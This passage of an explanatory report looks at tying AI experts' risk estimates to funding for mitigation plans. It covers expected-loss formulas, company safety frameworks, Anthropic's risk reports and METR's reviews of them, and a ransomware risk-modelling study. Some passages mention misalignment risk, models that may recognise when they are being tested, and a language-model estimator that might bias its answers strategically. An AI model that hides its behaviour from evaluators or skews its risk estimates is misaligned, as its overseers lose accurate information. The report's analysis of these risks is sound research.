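# Tying experts' risk estimates to mitigation funding inside AI companies

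## What does it mean to tie risk estimates to mitigation funding?

Tying risk estimates to mitigation funding means using experts' estimates of possible harms to help decide which protective measures an AI company pays for. The company's systems could cause many kinds of harm, and its budget for preventing them is limited. For example, criminals might use one of its models to break into other firms' networks, or a model with access to customers' files might leak them. Most such harms have no long record of accidents from which to calculate the odds, so the company has to ask experts. They estimate how likely a harm is and how much it would cost, first assuming that the company does nothing new and then assuming that it carries out a particular plan. If the plan would reduce the expected loss by more than the plan costs, there is a case for funding it.

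Such a rule could help people get safety measures approved. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers who build AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence), found that they had trouble justifying mitigation work because its benefits were abstract and its costs tangible. Twenty-two said it raised engineering costs, and ten said it competed with business priorities. Putting a money value on the harm lets a company compare the benefits of mitigation directly with its costs. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), a review about electricity grids, argues more generally that risk stays only weakly connected to the decisions that could reduce it unless some mechanism prices the remaining risk and passes that price to the people whose decisions affect it. Insurers do this through premiums, and a funding rule would do a similar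 job inside a company without an insurer.

The rule is also meant to influence the experts, who may take more care over an estimate that affects funding. But it may equally tempt them to skew the estimate.

### The people and the terms

Experts estimate the risk, staff propose plans for reducing it, and managers decide which plans to fund. The same person may do more than one of these jobs. The engineer who knows a weakness best may well estimate how dangerous it is, write the plan to fix it, and lead the team that would receive the funding.

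An *internal risk estimate* is a judgement by a company's own staff or invited experts of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. A careful company would get it through *expert elicitation*, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) defines as a formal method for drawing out expert judgements and combining them into probabilities, with the uncertainty stated. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts each gave four figures for every quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They wrote down their reasons, discussed one another's figures in an online workshop, and then revised their own separately. This was a research exercise, so it doesn't show how AI companies produce their estimates.

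The *expected loss* from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. A *mitigation plan* is a costed proposal for making a harm less likely or less severe. *Baseline risk* is the expected loss if the company does not carry out the plan, and *residual risk* is the expected loss if it does. Experts can give estimates for both cases. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study of 272 experts, participants judged how severe each harm would be over five years with and without cost-effective mitigations.

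The *mitigation value* of a plan, V, is then

V = (p₀ × L₀) − (p₁ × L₁) − C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, 0 and 1 mean without and with the plan, and C is the plan's cost. The *funding link* is whatever rule connects these estimates to the money.

Experts might estimate that a harm costing $500 million has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, and that a $3 million plan would cut the chance to 1.2% for that year. The baseline risk is then $10 million and the residual risk is $6 million. The company funds the plan because it avoids $4 million of expected loss, more than the plan costs. If the experts had instead estimated 1.5% and 1.0%, the plan would avoid only $2.5 million of expected loss, and the company would not fund it.

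| | Estimates of 2% and 1.2% | Estimates of 1.5% and 1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Residual risk | $6 million | $5 million |
| Avoided loss | $4 million | $2.5 million |
| Cost of the plan | $3 million | $3 million |
| Mitigation value | $1 million | −$0.5 million |
| Company's decision | funds the plan | refuses it |

A difference of half a percentage point in one answer and a fifth of a point in the other reverses the decision. An estimate that does this is a *pivotal estimate*. Since $3 million is 0.6% of $500 million, the plan pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance by more than 0.6 percentage points. Its value doesn't depend on how high the experts think the risk is to begin with. A panel that answered 6% and 5.2% would think the company three times as exposed at the start but would put the same value on the plan. The company needs its experts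 to estimate how much a plan reduces the risk, which may be harder to judge than the risk itself.

A plan could also avoid $4 million in expected losses by limiting the damage to $300 million, even if the probability stayed at 2%.

The expected loss in the formula is an average over all outcomes, including the rare terrible ones, but practical tools do not always report that average. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool built to help organisations analyse threats to their AI products. Experts enter best-case and worst-case figures for the size of a loss and the number of times it will occur. The tool draws 100,000 simulated outcomes from those ranges and displays the median as the "expected loss". For frequent, modest losses, the median and the average may not differ much. For the $500 million harm,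 the median outcome is a year in which the harm does not occur, so a manager who read it as the expected loss would put the baseline risk at zero and refuse every plan.

### How tightly the estimates bind the money

In the loosest arrangement, estimates inform a discussion and managers remain free to do as they like. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure of this kind, adapted from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors place each harm in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, often a factor of ten wide, because they think precise probabilities are out of reach for events without precedent. The results go into a report card, which decision-makers weigh alongside other evidence and their own criteria for acceptable risk. Bands that wide are adequate for a discussion, but they could not settle the example above, because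 all four of its probabilities fall in a single band from 1% to 10%.

In a tighter link, the company uses the estimates to rank competing plans and funds them from the top of the list until the budget runs out. A large advantage of ranking is that some kinds of error don't change the order. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank one intervention above another. If the experts in the example think everything is half as likely as it really is, every plan's estimated avoided loss per dollar falls by half and the order stays the same. The weakness is that the ranking doesn't show how large the budget should be, so somebody has to set it by other means.

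Under the tightest link, the estimates trigger funding by formula. The company commits in advance to fund any plan whose mitigation value is positive, or above some other cut-off, and managers give up most of their discretion. Here the halving error leads the company to reject the $3 million plan, because the plan now seems to avoid only $2 million in harm. Jackson and colleagues argue that directional estimates may be good enough for setting priorities, but that enforcing a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds. The same would seem to hold for a spending formula, but a company cannot use the upper bound for every harm without funding nearly everything.

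None of these arrangements pays experts for being right, though a company could do that separately. Google once ran an internal prediction market, Prophit, in which employees bet on future events. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* recounts that the organisers announced the first quarter's winners on stage next to one of the founders, and that about a fifth of all employees placed bets over the following three years. A bettor's reward depended on what later happened. A funding link instead moves money when the estimate comes in, and the money goes to a plan that the expert may or may not care about. A company could use either one alone or combine them, for instance through a *proper scoring rule*, a payment rule under which an expert with no other interest does best by reporting what they believe.

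### Who has proposed it

No one seems to have published a full description of the in-company arrangement, though several authors have described parts of it. The plainest version is a reader's passing comment under *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the financial stake that a company's risk evaluators have in its success. In the commenter's ideal, an evaluator estimates the risk objectively and the company then "takes (hopefully predefined) actions based on that estimate". This describes a formula link, but leaves out what the actions are, who pays for them, and how evaluators are affected by knowing that their number will trigger an action. The essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* says about as briefly that good foresight is useless to anyone who doesn't connect it to actual decisions.

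Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a much fuller process in *Dark Speculation*. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, insurance underwriters would estimate a frequency and a cost for each story, and decision-makers would combine the results. Frequency times average severity gives the expected loss, and a mitigation is an action that lowers it. They add that underwriting may help decide where scarce security resources should go. They do not claim that using the numbers this way would make the underwriters more careful.

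The most similar proposal that addresses the estimators' motives is a government scheme. Trout (2024) proposes compulsory disaster insurance for developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computing power. Developers would pay a fee for each run based on its risk. The labs would compete to supply the forecasts used to set the fees, independent experts would also make forecasts to keep the labs honest, and a payment rule would reward truthfulness and effort. But a developer in this scheme gains from a low estimate because it owes less, while a team inside a company that wants its plan funded gains from a high baseline.

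### Whose loss goes into the formula

L is still undefined. Inside a company, it would naturally mean the company's own loss, and tools for business users treat it that way. For example, von der Assen and colleagues list penalties and damage to reputation among the consequences of a data breach. Such a loss is capped, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, however much everyone else loses. An article in Lawfare argues that no single AI firm could cover the damages of a large enough catastrophe, so firms have reason to invest too little in preventing one. The damages can easily exceed the cap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* first set the lower bound for a "catastrophic" financial loss at $10 billion, but pilot testing showed that this was too low, and the paper notes that work on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more.

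Suppose the harm in the running example would cost the company $500 million and would also do $50 billion of damage to people who have no way to recover it. The probabilities stay at 2% and 1.2%. Counting only the company's losses, the plan still avoids $4 million a year in expected losses. Counting everyone's, it avoids $404 million. A plan with the same effect that cost $100 million would therefore be worth funding only if the company counted other people's losses, and better expert judgement would not change that. The grid review describes the same problem among electricity companies, where whoever invests in reducing risk may bear most of the cost and capture only part of the benefit. Liability law can make the company bear some of the outside loss, and the company can also choose to count it. Either way, its managers have to decide whose losses to include before they ask experts for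 an estimate, because the experts cannot answer without knowing that.

The gap between what reducing a risk is worth to society and what it is worth to a company is clearest when the risk is that AI kills everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers the value to society. Jones starts from the figure of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head (around $85,000), and $34 trillion across some 340 million Americans. A company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own possible loss could justify spending at most $10 billion to remove the same 1% risk.

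Removing the risk would be worth $34 trillion, but spending may not remove it. Jones therefore multiplies three things: how strongly the risk responds to spending, how big the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives, in years of present consumption. Low guesses for each give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, roughly the share of national income worth spending. The full model supports spending more. Its central case assumes a 1% risk ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

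These figures are for a country and don't show what any one developer should pay. They also depend on a probability that some people think nobody can supply. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes that case. Lohn (2026) takes a milder view in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, arguing that experts' figures are often best guesses but may still be the best evidence available, and that analysts have ways to handle uncertainty other than asking for a probability. Jones's answer, in an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), is that nobody has to believe in a 90% chance of disaster, since 1% already justifies large measures. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the case depends on extreme pessimism, and the surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites have median answers of 5% or 10%. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about reliability,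 because the spending his equation justifies drops to zero once the risk falls to about 0.24%, with the other central values held fixed. To use the equation to choose between spending 16% of GDP and nothing, a government would need experts who could tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 400 chance, for an event that has never happened.

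## How do AI companies estimate risk now, and do the estimates move money?

AI companies assess their models' risks mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to use or release, and what protections it needs. Policies called *safety frameworks* set out how a company will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports on particular models.

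The frameworks contain little about expected losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how much risk it creates. A company tests the model and, if the results pass a threshold, adds the safeguards that the framework attaches to that threshold. For example, a framework might require tighter security once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a test can show that the model has this ability, but not how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do. A company needs those figures to work out the mitigation value of a plan.

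### Release decisions, required safeguards and budgets

An assessment can lead to a release decision, a required safeguard or a budget. In a release decision, the company chooses whether to release the whole model, delay it or keep it in-house. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's current policy gives its chief executive, another senior executive, its board and a separate trust the chance to veto big advances in capability. Release decisions can involve a lot of money, since a delay may cost a company more in lost sales than any single safeguard would, but they don't direct any of that money to a particular mitigation plan.

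The frameworks already affect spending, because the safeguards they require cost money, but the amount doesn't depend on the expected loss. In the earlier example, a small change in the experts' answers decided whether the company funded a $3 million plan. Under a capability threshold, those answers don't matter, because whether the company must put the safeguard in place depends only on whether the model has crossed the threshold. The threshold also doesn't help managers choose between a $3 million version of the safeguard and a $30 million version that works slightly better.

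No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it divides its safety budget among plans according to how much risk each one would remove. That is weak evidence about what happens in private, because companies have little reason to publish how they set these budgets. Anthropic maintains a public roadmap of planned safety work, which thezvi describes as fully subject to change, but a list of plans doesn't show how the company chose them or how much money each one got.

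### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The reviewers scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. The reviewers gave each company a score on each criterion, 780 in all, and for each score they quoted the relevant passages and explained their reasoning.

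Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the shortfall is in measures at least one competitor already promises to take. For risk analysis, the best practices combined would earn only 28%, which suggests that companies can't simply borrow good methods from one another. The median for risk identification, which includes risk modelling (tracing how a hazard turns into harm), was 16%.

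A company that funded mitigations by formula would need someone with the authority to apply the rule and someone else to check that it had been applied. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on governance. The median score for having an executive whose job is to oversee risk was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors, the staff who check whether a company follows its own procedures. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto, and companies tended to qualify their promises with phrases such as "may consider".

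None of the companies scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. US aviation rules, by comparison, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the mitigations it chooses. Tying funding to risk estimates would nearly reverse that order, because the estimate would come first.

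SaferAI graded the companies against its own recommended approach, which favours explicit and preferably numerical limits, so a company that doubts the value of such numbers would score badly. It also graded written commitments, which a company may exceed or fall short of in practice. These documents have some legal force in California, which requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

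### Anthropic's risk reports

Risk reports come closer to an internal risk estimate, because in them a company's staff judge how dangerous specific models are. Four Anthropic employees wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and two more reviewed it, as did METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The report covers *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a deployed model contributing to a catastrophe by pursuing such aims.

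By August 2026 the reports had become much longer. That month's report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, the automation of research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment through a chain of claims, including that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall rating was "low".

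To use those ratings in a funding formula, managers would first have to turn each word into a probability. If "low" could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the baseline risk of a $50 billion catastrophe would be between $5 million and $500 million. When a rating rises from "very low" to "low", managers can infer that they should probably worry more, but not how much more to spend.

METR's staff reviewed the misalignment part of the August report two months later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were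 not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters for funding. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the rating gives little information about how much the safeguards reduce it, which the company needs to know to value a mitigation plan. The risk could also rise as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same. If the company's methods would miss that rise, funding tied to their results would not increase when it was most needed.

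Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI systems automating research and development, which could make progress too fast for people to manage. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February 2026 report had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to internal data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds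 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Informed people can therefore agree on a broad risk rating and still be unsure whether a model has passed a capability threshold.

### SaferAI's quantitative method

SaferAI has tried to produce the kind of figure that the frameworks lack. Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method that ends in a statement such as "there is an X% chance that yearly damage will exceed $Y". They have tested it most fully on cyberattacks.

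The analysts begin by choosing a scenario, which they define by who attacks, whom they attack and how. In one, a fairly skilled criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company through software exposed to the internet, locks its files and demands a ransom. The analysts then split the scenario into factors: the number of groups that attempt such attacks (N), the attempts each makes in a year (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from each success (D). The expected yearly loss is

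N × A × P × D

An attack has several stages, such as getting in, avoiding detection and encrypting files, and it fails if any stage fails. Experts therefore estimate the chance of success at each stage, assuming the attacker got through the one before. Multiplying those chances gives P, the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack had three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, P would be 5%.

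A company could use a model like this to value a mitigation plan. Suppose that a plan makes the middle stage harder and cuts its chance of success from 40% to 24%. P falls to 3%, and the expected loss falls with it, as in this invented example:

| | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 3% |
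| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $6 million |

The plan avoids $4 million a year, like the one in the earlier example, but now managers can see where the saving comes from. An expert who disagrees can dispute the 24% instead of the total.

In the third step, the analysts use past cases and crime statistics to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues call the result the baseline, which differs from the baseline risk in a funding decision. Next they pick tests that measure an AI system's capabilities. For cyberattacks they use Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix.

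Experts then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They do this twice, with a discussion in between. Because the estimates refer to a level of ability, the company can reuse them when a new model comes out by looking up the model's score and using the estimates for that level. This is useful because models improve quickly. The best-known ones went from solving 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 to more than half of it in late 2025.

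Finally, a computer combines the answers. It turns each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution, draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, because an expert who expects more attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage, and mixing experts' answers would hide that pattern. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses, from which a company can calculate the average needed for a funding formula.

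### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied the method to nine kinds of attack, but the researchers asked a panel of human experts about only one of them, the ransomware scenario. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers in the first round. The researchers say the process takes weeks or months.

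An expert who has to answer so many questions could easily stop thinking carefully. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI value, which would mean AI makes criminals less effective. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one factor. They may have had reasons, but someone who was tired or in a hurry might also answer this way. Nothing happens to experts whether they answer carefully or not, and without a record of outcomes, it is hard to tell which they did.

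The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Someone who knows that their peers disagree should generally be less sure. The researchers calculated a correlation for each expert, where 1 means the ranges widened consistently with distance from the group. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts evidently took much more account of disagreement than others. The correlations don't show who was accurate, since the whole group could be wrong.

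Because of the workload, the researchers tried using a language model in place of people. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and had it estimate the factors in all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare it with the human panel, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%.

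The risk model multiplies its quantities together, so errors in them compound. Halving the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack cuts the expected loss to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. If a formula tied funding to the estimates, a gap that large would decide whether most plans got funded. It is unclear which estimates were closer to the truth. The average of the human panel's simulated losses was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual outcomes, so it depended heavily on a small number of very bad ones. The language model sometimes predicted less extra risk from a more capable AI system, even though its instructions said that the system could also do all the easier tasks.

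The study also assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI system. It therefore estimated how much damage AI could add, but not how much of that damage a developer's safeguards would prevent, which a company would need to know to tie funding to the estimates. To value a mitigation plan, the experts would have to re-estimate every factor it affects, and the work would grow quickly if several plans were competing for money.

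### Finding people who can do it

The 22 participants in a 2026 workshop on risk modelling, reported by Jackson and colleagues, ran into the same problem. They thought that specialists in a field such as cybersecurity or biology gave the most valid estimates, but that useful answers also required an understanding of AI development, and few people know both. Jackson and colleagues expect that knowledge to spread. For now, structured elicitation is slow and expensive, typically needs an experienced facilitator, and works badly when experts have no earlier data to draw on.

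The participants considered two substitutes for specialists: generalist forecasters and language models. Some generalists with good track records can compete with specialists on certain questions, but the participants doubted they could do so on highly technical ones, such as how much a model helps with one stage of a cyberattack. Language models are cheaper and easier to use at scale, but a company would be using one AI system to judge the danger of another built in much the same way, and the two might share blind spots. A more capable system might also bias its answers strategically. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, alongside the judgements of its staff.

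A company that wants human estimates will therefore have few experts to choose from. Many of them will work for the company, perhaps on the safeguards being considered for funding.

### The case for capability thresholds, and what has changed

Companies had a respectable reason for relying on capability thresholds. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered limits on risk itself more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to decide how much risk to accept, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Judging by the scores in SaferAI's review, most companies adopted the thresholds without clearly stating how much risk they would accept.

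Since then, capability thresholds have lost some of their advantage. Participants in the 2026 workshop worried that models were reaching the top of the benchmarks and might recognise when someone was testing them. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold, which shows how hard the judgement has become. Regulators have also begun to ask for more. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, though it doesn't define them. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must be more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

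Developers now have at least one worked method for producing such estimates, which they largely lacked in 2024, but nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate. The AI catastrophes that matter most have never happened, so analysts can't check the estimates against past events, as they can with models of flood losses. The ransomware study recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage, which a company would be doing if it funded plans by formula.

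## Why would a link to funding make experts more careful?

No decision depended on how carefully the nine experts in the ransomware study answered. A funding link would give their answers consequences, and the argument is that this would make them more careful. Careful estimation takes effort, because an expert has to look up past cases, think through how the harm would happen and check that their answers are consistent. That effort is wasted if the estimate changes nothing. But a pivotal estimate decides whether the company carries out a plan. The expert probably cares whether it does, so knowing that funding may depend on their answer gives them a reason to work harder on it.

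This argument is about how much effort experts put into their estimates. The estimates will also become more accurate only if the extra work turns up something useful and the experts report it even when it counts against a plan they want.

### What the experts stand to gain

The argument works only if experts care about the funding decision. They might care for several reasons, one of which is concern about the harm. An engineer who worries that a model will leak customers' files wants the company to spend its money where it will prevent the most damage. That engineer benefits from an accurate estimate, whether high or low, so a company would most like its experts to have this motive.

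Experts also have their professional standing to protect. Managers are likely to read an estimate more closely if it commits them to spending $3 million, and an expert who can't defend their reasoning when questioned will lose credibility. This only encourages care if someone who reads the estimate can tell good reasoning from bad.

Experts may also work hard on their estimates because they want the company to carry out their own plan, and managers might turn down a plan based on sloppy numbers. But these experts have little reason to keep checking once the estimate is high enough to get the plan funded, and they may be tempted to exaggerate the risk.

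### When the effort is worthwhile

Extra effort is worthwhile for an expert when

q × G > c

where q is the chance that a careful estimate will change the decision, G is what the expert gains from the better decision, and c is what the effort costs them. Without a funding link q is close to zero, so even an expert who cares a great deal about the harm has little reason to spend another week on the estimate.

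Suppose a plan costs $3 million and is equally likely to avoid $2 million or $6 million in expected losses. If the company funds the plan without finding out which figure is right, it avoids $4 million in losses on average and comes out $1 million ahead. If it first learns the right figure from a careful estimate, it funds the plan only in the $6 million case, so it gains $3 million half the time and nothing the other half, or $1.5 million on average. The careful estimate is worth the difference, $0.5 million.

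If the plan would avoid either $4 million or $6 million, the careful estimate is worth nothing, because the company would fund the plan in both cases. The table shows these two examples and two others.

| Cost of plan | Loss avoided (equally likely) | Average gain without the estimate | Average gain with it | Value of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $2 million or $6 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
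| $3 million | $4 million or $6 million | $2 million | $2 million | $0 |
| $4 million | $2 million or $6 million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| $3 million | $2.9 million or $3.1 million | $0 | $0.05 million | $0.05 million |

The link therefore motivates experts most when the decision is close and the plan's true benefit could be well above or below its cost. In the third row, the plan would only break even on average, and the estimate is worth more than in any other row. The decision in the fourth row is just as close, but the estimate is worth only $50,000 because the company loses little by choosing wrongly.

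All of this assumes that a careful estimate is always right. In the first row, an estimate that identified the true case 90% of the time would be worth $0.3 million, and one that was right 80% of the time would be worth $0.1 million. At 75% or below, it would be worth nothing, because even when it pointed to the $2 million case, the chance of error would be high enough that the company would do at least as well by funding the plan.

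The value in the table also goes to the company, and the expert may benefit very little. In the first row, a careful estimate has a 50% chance of preventing a $1 million mistake by the company. If preventing that mistake is worth $1,000 to the expert, the effort is worthwhile to them only if it costs less than $500. It would be worthwhile to the company at any cost below $500,000. This is one reason to consider paying experts for accuracy as well.

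The link to funding does little to make experts more careful when an estimate is far from the funding cut-off. A company could therefore start with rough estimates for every plan and ask for careful ones only where the rough ones fall near the cut-off, so that experts know where their work could affect a decision. But the link gives experts no reason to study a harm that nobody has proposed a plan to address, however serious, because there is no funding decision to make about it.

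### When several experts share the work

Companies usually want more than one expert's opinion, and averaging several opinions makes each one less likely to change the decision. In the $500 million example, the experts expected the plan to cut the yearly chance of harm by 0.8 percentage points, and the plan needed to cut it by more than 0.6. An expert working alone could reverse the decision by answering 0.5. If three experts all started at 0.8, one of them would have to go below 0.2 to bring the average under 0.6. On a panel of nine, one expert would have to answer less than −1.0, which would mean the plan made the harm more likely.

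The panel's care matters as much as before, but each member benefits from a better decision whether or not they helped make it, so each can leave the work to the others. If all nine members do this, the company receives an average of their guesses.

That average may still be better than one expert's careful answer, because independent errors partly cancel out. A company could keep some of this benefit by giving each expert main responsibility for a few quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. It could also record who gave which figure, since an expert's reputation depends on their own answer even when the decision doesn't. Recording names also carries a risk. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers warn that people judged by results may stay close to the consensus, as some fund managers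 do, because they believe their employer can't fire everyone.

### Evidence from surveys that might change policy

Economists have argued for decades over a similar problem. Governments use surveys to find out how much people would pay for things that have no market price, such as a cleaner lake, and critics object that the answers are hypothetical. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, reply that the word "hypothetical" covers two different situations. They call a question *consequential* if respondents believe that their answers may influence a decision they care about. If respondents don't believe that, it makes no difference to them which answer they give, so economic theory can't predict what they will say.

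*Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2009) reviews experiments that compare the two situations. In one, Landry and List had visitors at a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, vote in groups on whether everyone present should pay a set price and receive a ticket stub from a famous football game. For some groups the majority vote was binding. For others, a coin flip decided whether a vote in favour would count. The remaining groups knew that no money would change hands. About 60 people voted under each condition, and the percentages voting yes were as follows:

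| Price | Binding vote | 50% chance of counting | Hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 33% | 32% | 84% |
| $10 | 19% | 20% | 75% |

A related experiment, with a price of $10, reduced the chance that the vote would count to 20%. Of those voters, 44% said yes, compared with 46% in a binding vote and 60% in a hypothetical one. So people answered much as they would in a binding vote, even when their vote had only a 20% chance of counting.

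Most companies would probably treat experts' estimates as advice, and another experiment in the review tested advisory votes. Vossler and Evans asked students whether everyone in their group should pay for a classroom recycling container. They told some students that the organisers would use the votes as advice, and that more yes votes would make the purchase more likely. Those students' answers did not differ significantly from answers in a binding vote, while students in a hypothetical vote appeared willing to pay about twice as much. This suggests that a link to funding could still make experts more careful if managers kept some discretion over the money.

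However, AI companies would have to convince the experts that their estimates would affect funding. In a survey about water quality in Iowa's lakes, respondents rated how likely the results were to affect policy. Those who expected at least a small effect gave similar answers about what they would pay. The answers of the fewer than 7% who expected no effect followed a different pattern.

Outside the laboratory, a village in Rhode Island surveyed residents about a public water supply before deciding whether to hold a referendum. In the survey, 48.4% of respondents favoured the supply at a cost of $250 a quarter per household, and 45.7% of voters later supported it.

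These studies show that consequences change people's answers, but not that they make people think harder, because deciding whether a ticket stub is worth $5 takes no research. The voters also knew they would have to pay if the measure passed, whereas an expert who recommends a $3 million plan pays nothing. Carson and Groves expect people to overstate their interest when saying yes is free and may bring them something they want, and surveys about voluntary donations tend to find that they do.

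Four of the laboratory studies come closer to testing the effort condition. The researchers told each participant how much money a successful vote would bring them and how much it would cost, so there was a correct way to vote. Participants voted in their own interest 556 times out of 603, or 92%. Most of the mistakes came when they had little to gain or lose, often 50 cents or less. People may have taken less care when a mistake would lose them little money, though some may have been voting to help the rest of the group.

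Yang, Toubia and de Jong (2015) measured attention directly in an experiment reported in *Attention, Information Processing and Choice in Incentive-Aligned Choice Experiments*. Participants chose between products and had a 0, 1%, 50%, 99% or 100% chance of getting what they chose. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if studying the options takes effort, people should take less care when their choice only might count than when it certainly will. They recorded response times and eye movements, and found that participants tended to pay more attention when their choice was more likely to count. The pattern may not be that simple, because another analysis using the same five probabilities found about as much attention to purely hypothetical choices as to those certain to count.

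The ticket-stub votes and the eye-tracking results can both be right. A small chance of affecting a decision may change what people say without making them study the question. That would be a problem for a large panel, where each expert has only a small chance of changing the outcome.

### When accountability improves judgement

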